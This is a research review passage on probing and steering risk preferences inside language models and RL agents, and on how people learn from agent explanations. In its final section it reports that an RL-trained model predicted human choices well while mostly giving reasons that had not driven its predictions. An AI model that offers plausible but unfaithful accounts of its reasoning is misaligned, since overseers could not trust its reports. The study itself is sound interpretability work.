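The fits in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and similar studies describe a language model's choices, so they cannot show whether anything in the network functions as λ. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for it directly by recording the network's internal activity while it processes a gamble, then changing that activity to see whether the choice changes. They have found directions in this activity that make a model bet more or less, but apparently none that acts like a parameter of prospect theory.

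### Readouts, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The values for a particular input are called activations, and researchers treat them as a vector h.

A readout predicts something about the model's behaviour from h. The simplest kind is linear:

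prediction = w·h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit recorded examples, then test the formula on new ones. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for less accurate ones.

Individual numbers in h are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites h as a sum of fixed directions:

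h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Each direction d belongs to a "feature", and f is how active that feature is. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping almost all the features at zero. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features and assigned 7,278 of them to economic topics, based on which texts activated them most. These topic labels describe when a feature is active, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output.

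Steering changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a vector u with a chosen strength c:

h ← h + c·u

One way to find u is to compare activations on contrasting answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. Subtracting the activations for the patient answer from those for the impatient one, over 250 such questions, gives a direction for short-sightedness. The method often fails, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that success depends more on the examples than on the model. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

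### Why prediction does not show causation

Suppose a network computes its bet from one activation, and also stores a copy of that activation that no later layer uses. A readout of the copy would predict the bet perfectly, but changing the copy would not change the bet. A readout can also succeed because the activation and the bet share a cause. For example, a gambling agent's remaining balance affects how much it bets, so activations that only track the balance will also predict the bet.

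In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer "Turkish" barely changed the probability of that answer. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter of the size. Similarly, *The Culture Within* (2026) found features that predicted whether a model would depart from a cultural norm stated in its prompt, but changing those features had little effect on whether it did. The edits changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they were strong enough to affect the output.

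A readout can also miss information that the model uses. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of financial documents, tracked 24 features associated with risk. In short documents, these features were about 60 times as active at a risky fact as at a neutral one. At the point where the model made its decision, they no longer distinguished the two kinds of document, even when the risky fact had affected the decision.

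*Utility Engineering* (2025) trained linear readouts on models' activations to predict the utilities that best explained each model's preferences between outcomes. The readouts were more accurate for larger models. The activations therefore contain information about what a model prefers, but the result does not show that the model uses that information to choose. The readouts also predict a utility for each outcome, not the loss-aversion parameter λ.

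### A preference map of Gemma-2-9B

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model that Google tuned to follow instructions. They first measured its preferences over gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, and a new random gamble replaced the one it rejected. They repeated this for 3,000 choices, shuffling the order of the options and never showing the model its earlier choices.

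Gambles that the model likes survive longer, so the record of winners shows what it prefers. Suppose the model chooses A over B with probability

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

In the long run, each gamble then appears among the winners in proportion to π. This is the logistic choice rule again, with π equal to e^(k·U), where U is subjective value and k is choice sensitivity. Researchers can therefore measure subjective value from the logarithm of the density of winners, without assuming a formula for U.

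Expected utility and CPT make different predictions about the map. Suppose a tiny amount of probability moves from the $50 outcome to the $100 and $0 outcomes, leaving the gamble equally attractive. Under expected utility, the share that goes to $100 is the same for every gamble, at 50% for a risk-neutral agent and about 71% for one with a square-root utility. Under CPT, the share depends on the gamble. With the 1992 medians, it is about 31% for a gamble with a 5% chance of $100 and a 45% chance of $50, and about 83% if the chance of $100 rises to 50% while the chance of $50 stays the same.

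Zhu and colleagues found that neither theory matched the map even roughly. The evidence against expected utility is stronger, because the theory predicts a constant share for any utility curve. They drew CPT's predictions for only one set of parameters (an exponent of 0.88 and γ = 0.52) and did not fit them to the model's choices, so other values might match better. Smoothing the 3,000 choices into a map could also have distorted its shape. The map contains no information about λ, because none of the gambles involved a loss.

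### Steering with the map

To connect the map to the network, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to describe in one word how appealing each gamble was, and recorded its activations. They then used lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, to predict a gamble's value on the map from the activations. Each layer's weights became its steering vector, which let them test whether the weights that predict value also control behaviour.

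The test used four gambles in the style of Kahneman and Tversky. Two offered an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. The other two had the same numbers as losses. Adding the vector made the model choose the gambles more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. A third vector, fitted to the model's stated buying prices for the gambles, also changed its choices.

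The effect is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same four gambles they used to measure the effect. For both vectors that worked, the best layer was layer 39 of 42. The paper's sample prompt lists the gamble as option A and the sure amount as option B. Unless the researchers also swapped the order, a vector that simply favoured the letter A would have produced the same result.

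The method also transferred to other tasks. Steering changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, from bungee jumping to passing off someone else's work as one's own. This effect is harder to explain as a preference for one answer letter. But steering changed the ratings most effectively at layer 8, which has its own vector, so the results do not show that one direction controls both choices and ratings. When the model completed sentences about the activities, steering towards risk made it call stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense", though it still called cheating on an exam "a very bad idea".

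The direction also depends on how the researchers elicited the preferences. The vector from the map and the vector from the stated prices used the same activations, but their correlation was −0.63 in layer 1, 0.04 in layer 10 and 0.64 in layer 41. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering changed the model's ratings of activities but had almost no effect on the four gambles, because the model always chose the risky option.

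If the direction pushes the model towards the gamble for both gains and losses, as Zhu and colleagues describe, it does not correspond to any single parameter of prospect theory. In these four choices, λ cannot change which option an agent prefers, and a lower exponent or a heavier weight on small chances would push the agent towards the gamble for one of gains and losses and away from it for the other. A network can therefore have a usable risk direction even if it does not contain prospect theory's parameters.

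### Language models at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, revised for NeurIPS 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues combined a longer behavioural experiment with measurements inside two models. They use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of betting and do not claim that the models feel cravings. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played the games, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers did not train them on the games.

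In the main game, a model started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the bet with 30% probability, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best policy was to stop at once. When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did.

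In the investment game, the models could stop or choose between three gambles that lost money on average and had different spreads of outcomes. The open models, for example, could take a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times their investment or a 10% chance of getting back 9 times. Asking the models to set their own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. It also made them choose the most variable gamble more often, although this gamble lost as much on average as the least variable one.

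Lee and colleagues measured risk-taking with three indicators:

- Betting aggression is the average share of the balance that the model bets.
- Loss chasing is the average relative increase in this share after a loss, with decreases counted as zero.
- Extreme betting is the proportion of rounds in which the model bets at least half its balance.

The second indicator rises as the balance falls, even if the bet stays the same. After losing the first bet from a balance of $100, a player who always bets $10 goes from betting 10% of the balance to 11%, an 11% increase. A player who always bets $30 goes from 30% to 43%, a 43% increase. After a single loss, the average increase was 10% with fixed bets and 58% with free ones. Some of that difference must come from the larger bets, even if the models never raised them. For this reason, Lee and colleagues describe the indicator as a measure of exposure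 to risk after a loss.

Free betting differs from fixed betting in several ways, so the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B one extra freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankruptcy | Average bet | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
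| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

Models went bankrupt more often because they could revise their bets after a loss, even though their bets were smaller. A model that can lower its bet can keep playing, and playing a losing game for many rounds tends to end in bankruptcy. A separate test with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this. With the same maximum bet under both rules, bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the models could choose their bets.

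The models may also have failed to work out what the odds implied. In another run, Lee and colleagues told them that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best. With free betting, Llama's bankruptcy rate fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 15% to zero.

### Loss chasing without loss aversion

In prospect theory, loss chasing and loss aversion have different causes. Suppose an agent counts gains and losses from its starting balance of $100. It has lost $40 and can stop or bet $20 on the slot machine. Winning would recover the $40, and losing would leave it $60 down. With the 1992 medians, stopping has a subjective value of −57.8 and betting −48.6, so the agent bets. With λ = 1, the values are −25.7 and −21.6, and it still bets. The curvature and the probability weights cause the chase, while λ multiplies both values equally and so doesn't affect the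 choice.

Before its first bet, the same agent would choose not to play, and a higher λ would strengthen that preference. Heavy betting in these games is therefore not evidence of a high λ.

### Reading the bet and changing it

Lee and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which sparse autoencoders were publicly available. They recorded the activations in layer 22 at each decision and used the autoencoders to convert them into features. Because the balance and the round number affect the indicators, they first removed the part of each indicator that these two variables predicted. They then picked the 200 features most closely related to what was left, fitted a linear readout and tested it on games not used in the fitting. For the tests, they also added a third game, the "mystery wheel", which resembles roulette but whose odds are never shown.

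| Game | Model | R², betting aggression | R², loss chasing | R², extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Gemma | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Slot machine | Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investment | Gemma | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Investment | Llama | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Mystery wheel | Gemma | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Mystery wheel | Llama | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Most of these scores are above chance but low, and which indicator is easiest to predict depends on the game. A readout from one game also did worse on another than guessing the average. For Gemma on the slot machine, the game record alone gave an R² of 0.14, the features alone gave 0.17, and the two together gave 0.20, so the activations add a little to what an observer could work out from the game. Lee and colleagues call them weak signals for monitoring.

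To look for a cause, they built another direction from the model's own bets. They scored each bet by how large it was compared with what was usual at the same balance and round. The direction was the average activation for the boldest quarter of rounds minus the average for the most cautious quarter. They added it to six consecutive layers at various strengths. In a second test, they removed it by subtracting the part of h that lies along u, a vector of length 1:

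h ← h − (h·u)·u

Adding the direction raised bets in both models more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. The direction from the sparse-feature readout passed neither test, although it predicted betting aggression on new games.

The paper concludes that the direction used to read out risk differs from the one that controls the bet, but one of its results complicates this. When the researchers fitted a linear readout of the same indicator to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, adding the readout's direction changed the bets. The average bet rose from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at +3. This run had no random directions for comparison, but the rise suggests that the earlier attempt failed because of the choice of features. Some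 readouts of betting can be used to change it, but only an intervention can show which ones.

The behaviour-built direction does not seem to represent a general attitude to risk either. In Gemma, adding the slot-machine direction raised bets on the slot machine but made the model choose risky options less often in the investment game. A direction built from risky choices in the investment game had the opposite effects. A single risk parameter should not make the model take more risk in one game and less in another. Lee and colleagues had predicted these reversals from the angles between the directions, so they count them as successful transfer. Seven of ten such predictions were correct, one short of the target they had set in advance, which is a partial success for controlling the model.

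### What an internal λ would have to do

Evidence for an internal λ would be a direction, or another adjustable quantity in the network, that changes how much losses count without changing how the agent treats gains or probabilities. The table shows how changing λ would differ from other changes to a risk-neutral agent. The first two columns give the smallest gain for which the agent accepts a coin flip with the stated loss. The last two give the sure amount it values the same as the flip.

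| Change to the agent | Gain needed, loss of $10 | Gain needed, loss of $100 | Flip for +$100 or nothing | Flip for −$100 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $100 | +$50 | −$50 |
| λ rises to 2 | $20 | $200 | +$50 | −$50 |
| Exponents fall to 0.5 | $10 | $100 | +$25 | −$25 |
| γ and δ fall to 0.61 | $10 | $100 | +$42 | −$42 |
| CARA curve with c = 0.01 | $11.11 | No gain is enough | +$38 | −$62 |
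| Every gamble costs an extra $5 in value | $20 | $110 | +$45 | −$55 |

Only changing λ doubles the required gain at both stakes and leaves the last two columns unchanged. A test with a single loss of $10 could not distinguish this change from a general reluctance to gamble. The direction Zhu and colleagues found shifts choices towards or away from gambles in general, so it resembles the last two rows more than the λ row.

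The effect should also carry over to other tasks. An adjustment that doubles λ for coin flips should also double it in the investment game and for losses of points or computing time, without further tuning. Removing the adjustment should undo the effect, and adjustments of the same size in random directions should not reproduce it.

Ordinary steering may be the wrong tool for this test, because it adds a fixed vector, while λ multiplies. Suppose a network accepts a coin flip when the gain G exceeds λ·L, and it reads the loss L from the part of h along u. Adding c·u changes the condition to G > λ·(L + c). The agent now demands an extra λ·c for every flip, whatever the stakes, but λ itself is the same. To multiply λ by m, researchers would have to scale that part of h:

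h ← h + (m − 1)·(h·u)·u

Removing the slot-machine direction is the case m = 0, and Lee and colleagues also tried removing half of it, which is m = 1/2. Researchers can therefore already scale a direction, but to scale losses they would have to apply the operation to a direction that represents losses. Adding a vector might also scale losses, because later layers are not linear. Researchers can test this by varying the stakes.

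### The closest attempts

No published study appears to have met these conditions, either in a language model or in an agent trained only by reinforcement learning. The closest may be the work of Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, who added a "fear" direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. They offered it coin flips with a gain G and a loss L, and fitted the formula

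P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁·G − b₂·L)))

The ratio b₂/b₁ is λ, and −b₀/b₁ is an "entry fee", a fixed gain that the model requires before it accepts any loss. Without steering, the model showed little sign of loss aversion. Steering along the fear direction produced a positive entry fee, which Tak and colleagues consider consistent with greater sensitivity to losses. But in the linear example above, an added vector would also produce a fixed fee while leaving λ unchanged. With λ = 1 and a fee of $10, an observer would estimate λ at 2 from losses of $10 and at 1.1 from losses of $100.

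The direction was not specific to losses, since it also lowered the exponent for gains below 1 and made the model underweight small and moderate probabilities. It gave the model's written reasoning a fearful tone, so it may have affected the choices through that text. When the researchers instead described the fear in the prompt, the model rejected every flip, so they could not estimate λ.

Chen and colleagues ran a better test of selectivity on Gemma-2-9B. Increasing a feature labelled "Risk Aversion" gradually moved the model from a risky investment to a safe one. The researchers then offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other. It chose the better project at every strength they tried, so the feature did not simply disrupt its judgement. Telling the model in the prompt to be more risk-averse eventually made it choose the worse project, and also changed many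 unrelated features. These side effects are a reason for caution about risk parameters fitted to personas. However, an agent with a higher λ, a more curved utility or a general reluctance to gamble would also choose the better of two equally risky projects, so the test does not show which of these the feature represents.

*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changes in which words a model attends to after it is trained to be loss-averse. It also describes a "risk dimension" in the activations of models trained with its full method. These observations of activity do not show whether the dimension affects any choice.

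Risk preferences would be easier to find inside a network whose risk attitude is already known. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the risk attitudes of twelve language models from the scores the models gave to possible answers. All were risk-averse, but the estimates changed with the prompt. Because the scores are the last step before the answer, they measure preferences more finely than choices do, but they don't show how the network arrived at them. Buchanan and Foster also showed that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen risk attitude, which other researchers could then look for inside it.

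Agents trained only by reinforcement learning are smaller and simpler to examine. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) reports that, in one agent that had learned to reproduce a time interval, the combined activity of 128 memory units worked like a counter that built up during the interval. The bandit players of Delétang and colleagues also have 128 memory cells. Their risk parameter has five known settings, and the urn players of Grau-Moya and colleagues have known settings too. The published results for both sets of players cover only their choices.

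The risk attitude of such a player is the same in every situation, so a readout trained on one player would have no variation to predict. Researchers would have to compare players with different settings, or train a single player that receives λ as an input and test it on values it has not seen. Even a perfectly loss-averse player might not represent λ as a separate quantity. If its training reward counts each loss double, the network can learn the doubled values directly, and its choices would fit λ = 2 even though it never multiplies a loss by λ.

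## What people learn from such explanations, compared with other methods

Telling people that an agent is loss-averse might help them predict its choices or notice when it goes wrong, even if nothing inside its network works like the loss-aversion parameter λ. No controlled study seems to have tested this. Researchers have fitted loss aversion and risk curvature to many agents, but apparently haven't shown people the results and checked what they learned.

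Descriptions of an agent's personality seem equally untested, and they may help less. Okada and colleagues note that the correlation between a person's broad traits and any specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. In their agents, the fitted curvature exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 with personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and from 0 to 1.35 with personas that described an attitude to risk. The Big Five personas also changed how the agents learned, so a fitted difference in behaviour could not be attributed to risk attitude alone.

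### What reward bars and saliency maps taught people

The closest study of readers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. On each turn, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

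All four groups saw the map, the agent's moves and the score. The first saw nothing else. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The third saw reward bars instead, and the fourth saw both.

The reward bars come from a method called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort, and chooses the action with the highest total:

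Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Each bar shows one of these six terms, which the agent adds up when it chooses, so the bars are faithful by design. A λ fitted to the agent's behaviour is not guaranteed to be faithful.

Participants predicted 14 of the agent's moves, each time before seeing the move and its explanation. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

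People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than people who saw neither. Reward bars improved the description scores on average, but the benefit of saliency maps was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). No group got better at predicting the agent's moves over time. On three moves, the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate and the group that saw neither was the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people. The group that saw both ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

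The game was simple and the session was short, so the results may not hold for other agents. But they suggest that a reader could learn to describe an agent as loss-averse without getting better at predicting its behavior.

### The agent that seemed paranoid

The reward bars also showed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia", because after training the agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. Only eight participants mentioned it, all of whom had seen the reward bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map full of friendly forts.

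The cause was the learning rule, SARSA. It differs from Q-learning only in that each update uses the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the value of the best available action. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, and some of these actions hit allies. SARSA therefore learned values that were right for an agent that would keep making such mistakes, and those values stayed the same after training, when the agent no longer explored.

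Suppose that one of the four targets is always an ally, that the agent loses 100 points for destroying it, and that the agent acts at random 10% of the time. It hits the ally by accident on 2.5% of turns, for an average loss of 2.5 points per turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, accidents on all later turns lower the value of staying in the game by 22.5 points. If survival is otherwise worth 20 points, being destroyed has a higher value for the agent than surviving. The participant with the highest-scoring description noticed this, writing that the agent gave its own destruction a positive value.

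An observer could easily mistake this for loss aversion, although SARSA weights gains and losses equally. An engineer who made this mistake might reduce the penalty for harming allies, which could make the agent more likely to harm them. It would be better to reduce exploration to zero before training ends and let the values adjust. The bars accurately showed what the agent computed, but the researchers had to examine the training algorithm to find out why.

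### One declined gamble, explained in several ways

In the earlier example based on Chen's model, three agents choose a sure +1 over a gamble with a 65% chance of +24 and a 35% chance of −30. One has a built-in λ of 2.25, another is near a catastrophe, and the third had bad early luck.

Reward bars would tell the agents apart. Suppose the first agent is far from the catastrophe, the second is right next to it, and the third lost three of its first four gambles. Leaving out later rewards, the bars for the gamble would be:

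| Agent | Gain | Loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in λ of 2.25 | +15.6 | −23.6 | 0 |
| Next to a catastrophe | +15.6 | −10.5 | −33.3 |
| Bad early luck | +6.0 | −22.5 | 0 |

The loss bars of the first and third agents are almost the same, so a reader who looked only at losses would confuse the two. The gain bars differ because the third agent underestimates its chance of winning, which a reader can see only by knowing the true odds. The method works best if developers separate the types of reward before training, and it is of little use for a language model that never received a payoff for its gambles.

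Feature attribution divides responsibility for a choice among the agent's input features. A common version, the Shapley value, measures how much the expected output changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the second agent accepts 60% of all gambles, 30% of those with a loss this large, 20% of those offered when its balance is this low, and none when both are true. The size of the loss gets the average of −30 and −20, or −25 percentage points. The balance gets the average of −40 and −30, or −35. The balance would get zero for both the agent with the built-in λ and the unlucky agent because it has no effect on their choices, so attribution would not distinguish these two.

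A third approach, distillation, trains a simple model to imitate the agent. In Chen's example, the rule "play safe in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, otherwise gamble" exactly describes the agent near the catastrophe. For the other two agents, the rule would be "never take this gamble". These rules are easy to follow but don't predict what the agents would do if a gamble had different stakes.

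A risk parameter can be used to predict how an agent's choice will change when the stakes change. With λ = 2.25 and no other distortions, reducing the possible loss from 30 to 10 raises the value of the gamble from −8.0 to 7.7, so the first agent should accept. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, divides explanations into those of a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. A risk parameter explains a whole policy, and its appeal is that one number could cover many decisions.

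Some explanations of "risk" describe the danger of a situation rather than the agent's attitude to it. The method in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) examines the states an agent could reach within a few steps and finds the features that bring it closer to failure. For a simulated walking robot in danger of falling, these were the angle and speed of its front leg. A reckless robot and a cautious one in the same position would get the same explanation. For the declined gamble, such a method could identify the low balance that λ does not account for.

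### Readable imitations and their fidelity

Some recent methods combine attribution with distillation. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) applies one such method to agents that play Atari video games. The method compresses each screen into 16 numbers, calculates Shapley values for them and groups the results into one cluster per action. It then finds borderline cases between the clusters, labels each with the action the original agent would take, and fits a decision tree or a regression to these labeled cases.

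Fidelity here is the share of states in which a simple model chooses the same action as the agent it imitates. A logistic regression for the game MsPacman reached 82.9% but played badly. A decision tree for RoadRunner reached 54.7%, yet scored higher than the agent. Someone who predicted the agent's actions by following that tree perfectly would be right little more than half the time.

Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning. Participants used a tree to work out the action in selected MsPacman states and rated how much they trusted it. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the agent would have acted differently. For example, if people follow a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent 80% of the time, they correctly follow a tree that matches the agent in about 72% of cases, assuming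 the errors are independent. The tree's features also have no names. Its first test is whether feature 12 is below about 14,173, which a person can check without learning anything about the game.

A distilled rule can be much clearer when the inputs have a meaning. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, trained a linear model to imitate an agent that traded a financial asset. The training favoured actions that the agent valued highly as well as those it was likely to take, which put more weight on decisions where a mistake would be expensive. The resulting rule was to buy when buy orders at the best price exceeded sell orders, and otherwise to bet on a fall. Standard importance scores had been high for most of the agent's inputs and had not revealed this pattern.

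If that agent passed up a profitable trade, the balance of orders would probably explain the decision better than its attitude to risk. However, Dispoto and colleagues judged the linear model by its returns and did not test it on readers. Its returns were similar to the agent's, but that does not show how often the two made the same trades.

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) distilled agents for nine control tasks into short sets of rules. In one task, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, two rules performed as well as the original network. The team measured fidelity by the squared difference between the rules' actions and the network's. A small error did not always mean good performance, because small deviations can add up over many steps.

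Six language models rated how easy the rules were to interpret. On the car task, they gave the rules 4.3 out of 5 and ordinary decision trees 2.1. The study left a survey of people for future work, so it is unknown whether people would agree. The rules did help to correct agents. A program mirrored a rule, for example from left to right, and used the mirrored rule to override the agent's decisions. This improved the agent's return by up to 5.0% in a task of balancing two connected poles.

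A study of risk parameters could use Anderson and colleagues' procedure with agents whose risk attitude is known. Some readers would see only λ, some would see λ with its reference point and the gambles used to fit it, and others would see reward bars or a plain list of past choices. The list would be a control, since people might predict just as well from examples. The researchers should score predictions against the agent's own choices, including some at new stakes. They could also ask readers which change to the agent or its environment would make it accept a gamble, because the three agents in the table need different changes.

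### Investment agents with built-in personalities

Developers can also start with a human description and train an agent to match it. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, trained five agents to invest 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month over about 30 years, one for each of the Big Five traits. Experts rated how well different assets suited each personality, and these ratings produced a target allocation. The agent's objective was

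J = E[R] − c · (average squared gap between its allocation and the target)

R is the change in the portfolio's value, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

| Trait | Target allocation | Final value (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 84% stocks, 16% luxury goods | 22.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 65% mortgage repayments, 28% property, 7% savings | 18.8 |
| Extraversion | 100% stocks | 27.7 |
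| Agreeableness | 44% savings, 36% stocks, the rest mortgage repayments | 20.5 |
| Neuroticism | 64% savings, 24% mortgage repayments, 12% stocks | 16.4 |

A customer's advice is a weighted mix of the five policies. Anyone can read the personality targets, which makes the system more transparent than a network trained only for profit. But a personality label may still explain nothing about a particular agent's behavior. The extraversion agent bought only stocks, but this was also the most profitable policy, so an agent with no personality target would have done the same.

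The agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings towards the end of the period. Maree and Omlin describe this as learning to avoid risk, although neither the reward nor the penalty explicitly includes risk avoidance. They do not know which of the two caused it. The targets are one possible source, since the experts took each asset's risk into account in their ratings.

The agents might also move into savings over time without being risk-averse. The penalty compares an agent's average allocation with the target, so an agent may be able to meet the target by buying stocks early and saving later. Suppose stocks grow by 7.8% a year and savings by 3%. With 30 years left, 100 kroner becomes about 952 in stocks and 243 in savings. With five years left, the amounts are 146 and 116. An agent that has to save at some point therefore loses much less by doing so late. Researchers could test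 this explanation by making stocks grow at a perfectly steady rate. If the agents still moved into savings, avoiding risk could not be the reason.

Maree and Omlin did not ask customers whether the personalities helped them understand or predict the advice. A description used in training can also leave out some of what the training changes. Dhoot and colleagues tested whether their character-trained language models agreed with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would give the best news about the outcome. The smaller Qwen model's agreement fell from 63% to 54% after training on one of the simplest risk-averse descriptions, and to 47% after training on a risk-seeking one. The largest Gemma model's agreement barely changed.

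### Explanations learned from rewards for prediction

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model to explain people's risky choices in words. This was a separate project from the Gemma steering experiments. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read a choice between two gambles, wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people would choose each option. Its main reward was

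R = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

An answer could earn up to 0.5 more for its format, which included putting the reasoning before the prediction. The reward did not depend on whether the reasons were true. The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

After training on 13,102 problems, the model had a mean squared error of 0.0148 on 1,462 new ones. Two forms of supervised fine-tuning, which produced predictions without reasons, had similar errors (0.0144 and 0.0155). An earlier neural network based on prospect theory had an error of 0.0204. Expected value and risk aversion appeared most often in the model's reasoning, followed by loss aversion, which appeared about a third as often as risk aversion.

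The trained model's accuracy depends on the reasoning it writes. When Zhu and colleagues gave the original model the trained model's reasoning, without the final answer, the original model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they gave the trained model the original model's reasoning, the trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695. These results are stronger evidence that the reasoning affects the predictions than fluent text alone would be.

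This result does not show which part of the text mattered. The reasoning often ended with an overall judgement about which option people would prefer, and the second model could have used only that sentence and not the psychology before it. One could test whether a stated reason matters by removing it, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, and checking whether the prediction changes.

Training on artificial choices with a known cause gave the most informative results. In one version, the simulated people always chose the option with the higher expected value. The model learned to focus on expected value, but still sometimes gave risk aversion as a reason. In another version, the share of simulated people choosing each option depended only on how many possible outcomes the options had, and options with fewer outcomes were more popular. The model's reward for accuracy rose towards 0.97 out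 of 1, but complexity aversion rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons it gave. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model kept giving other reasons because the prompt still asked about human choices. The model could therefore predict almost perfectly while mostly giving reasons that had not influenced the choices.

Twenty volunteers, mostly from psychology and computer science, also compared pairs of explanations. They judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the original model's 61.5% of the time, but they did not use either explanation to predict a choice. The trained model's reasons therefore sounded somewhat better to informed readers, but this is only weak evidence of whether those reasons were behind its predictions.
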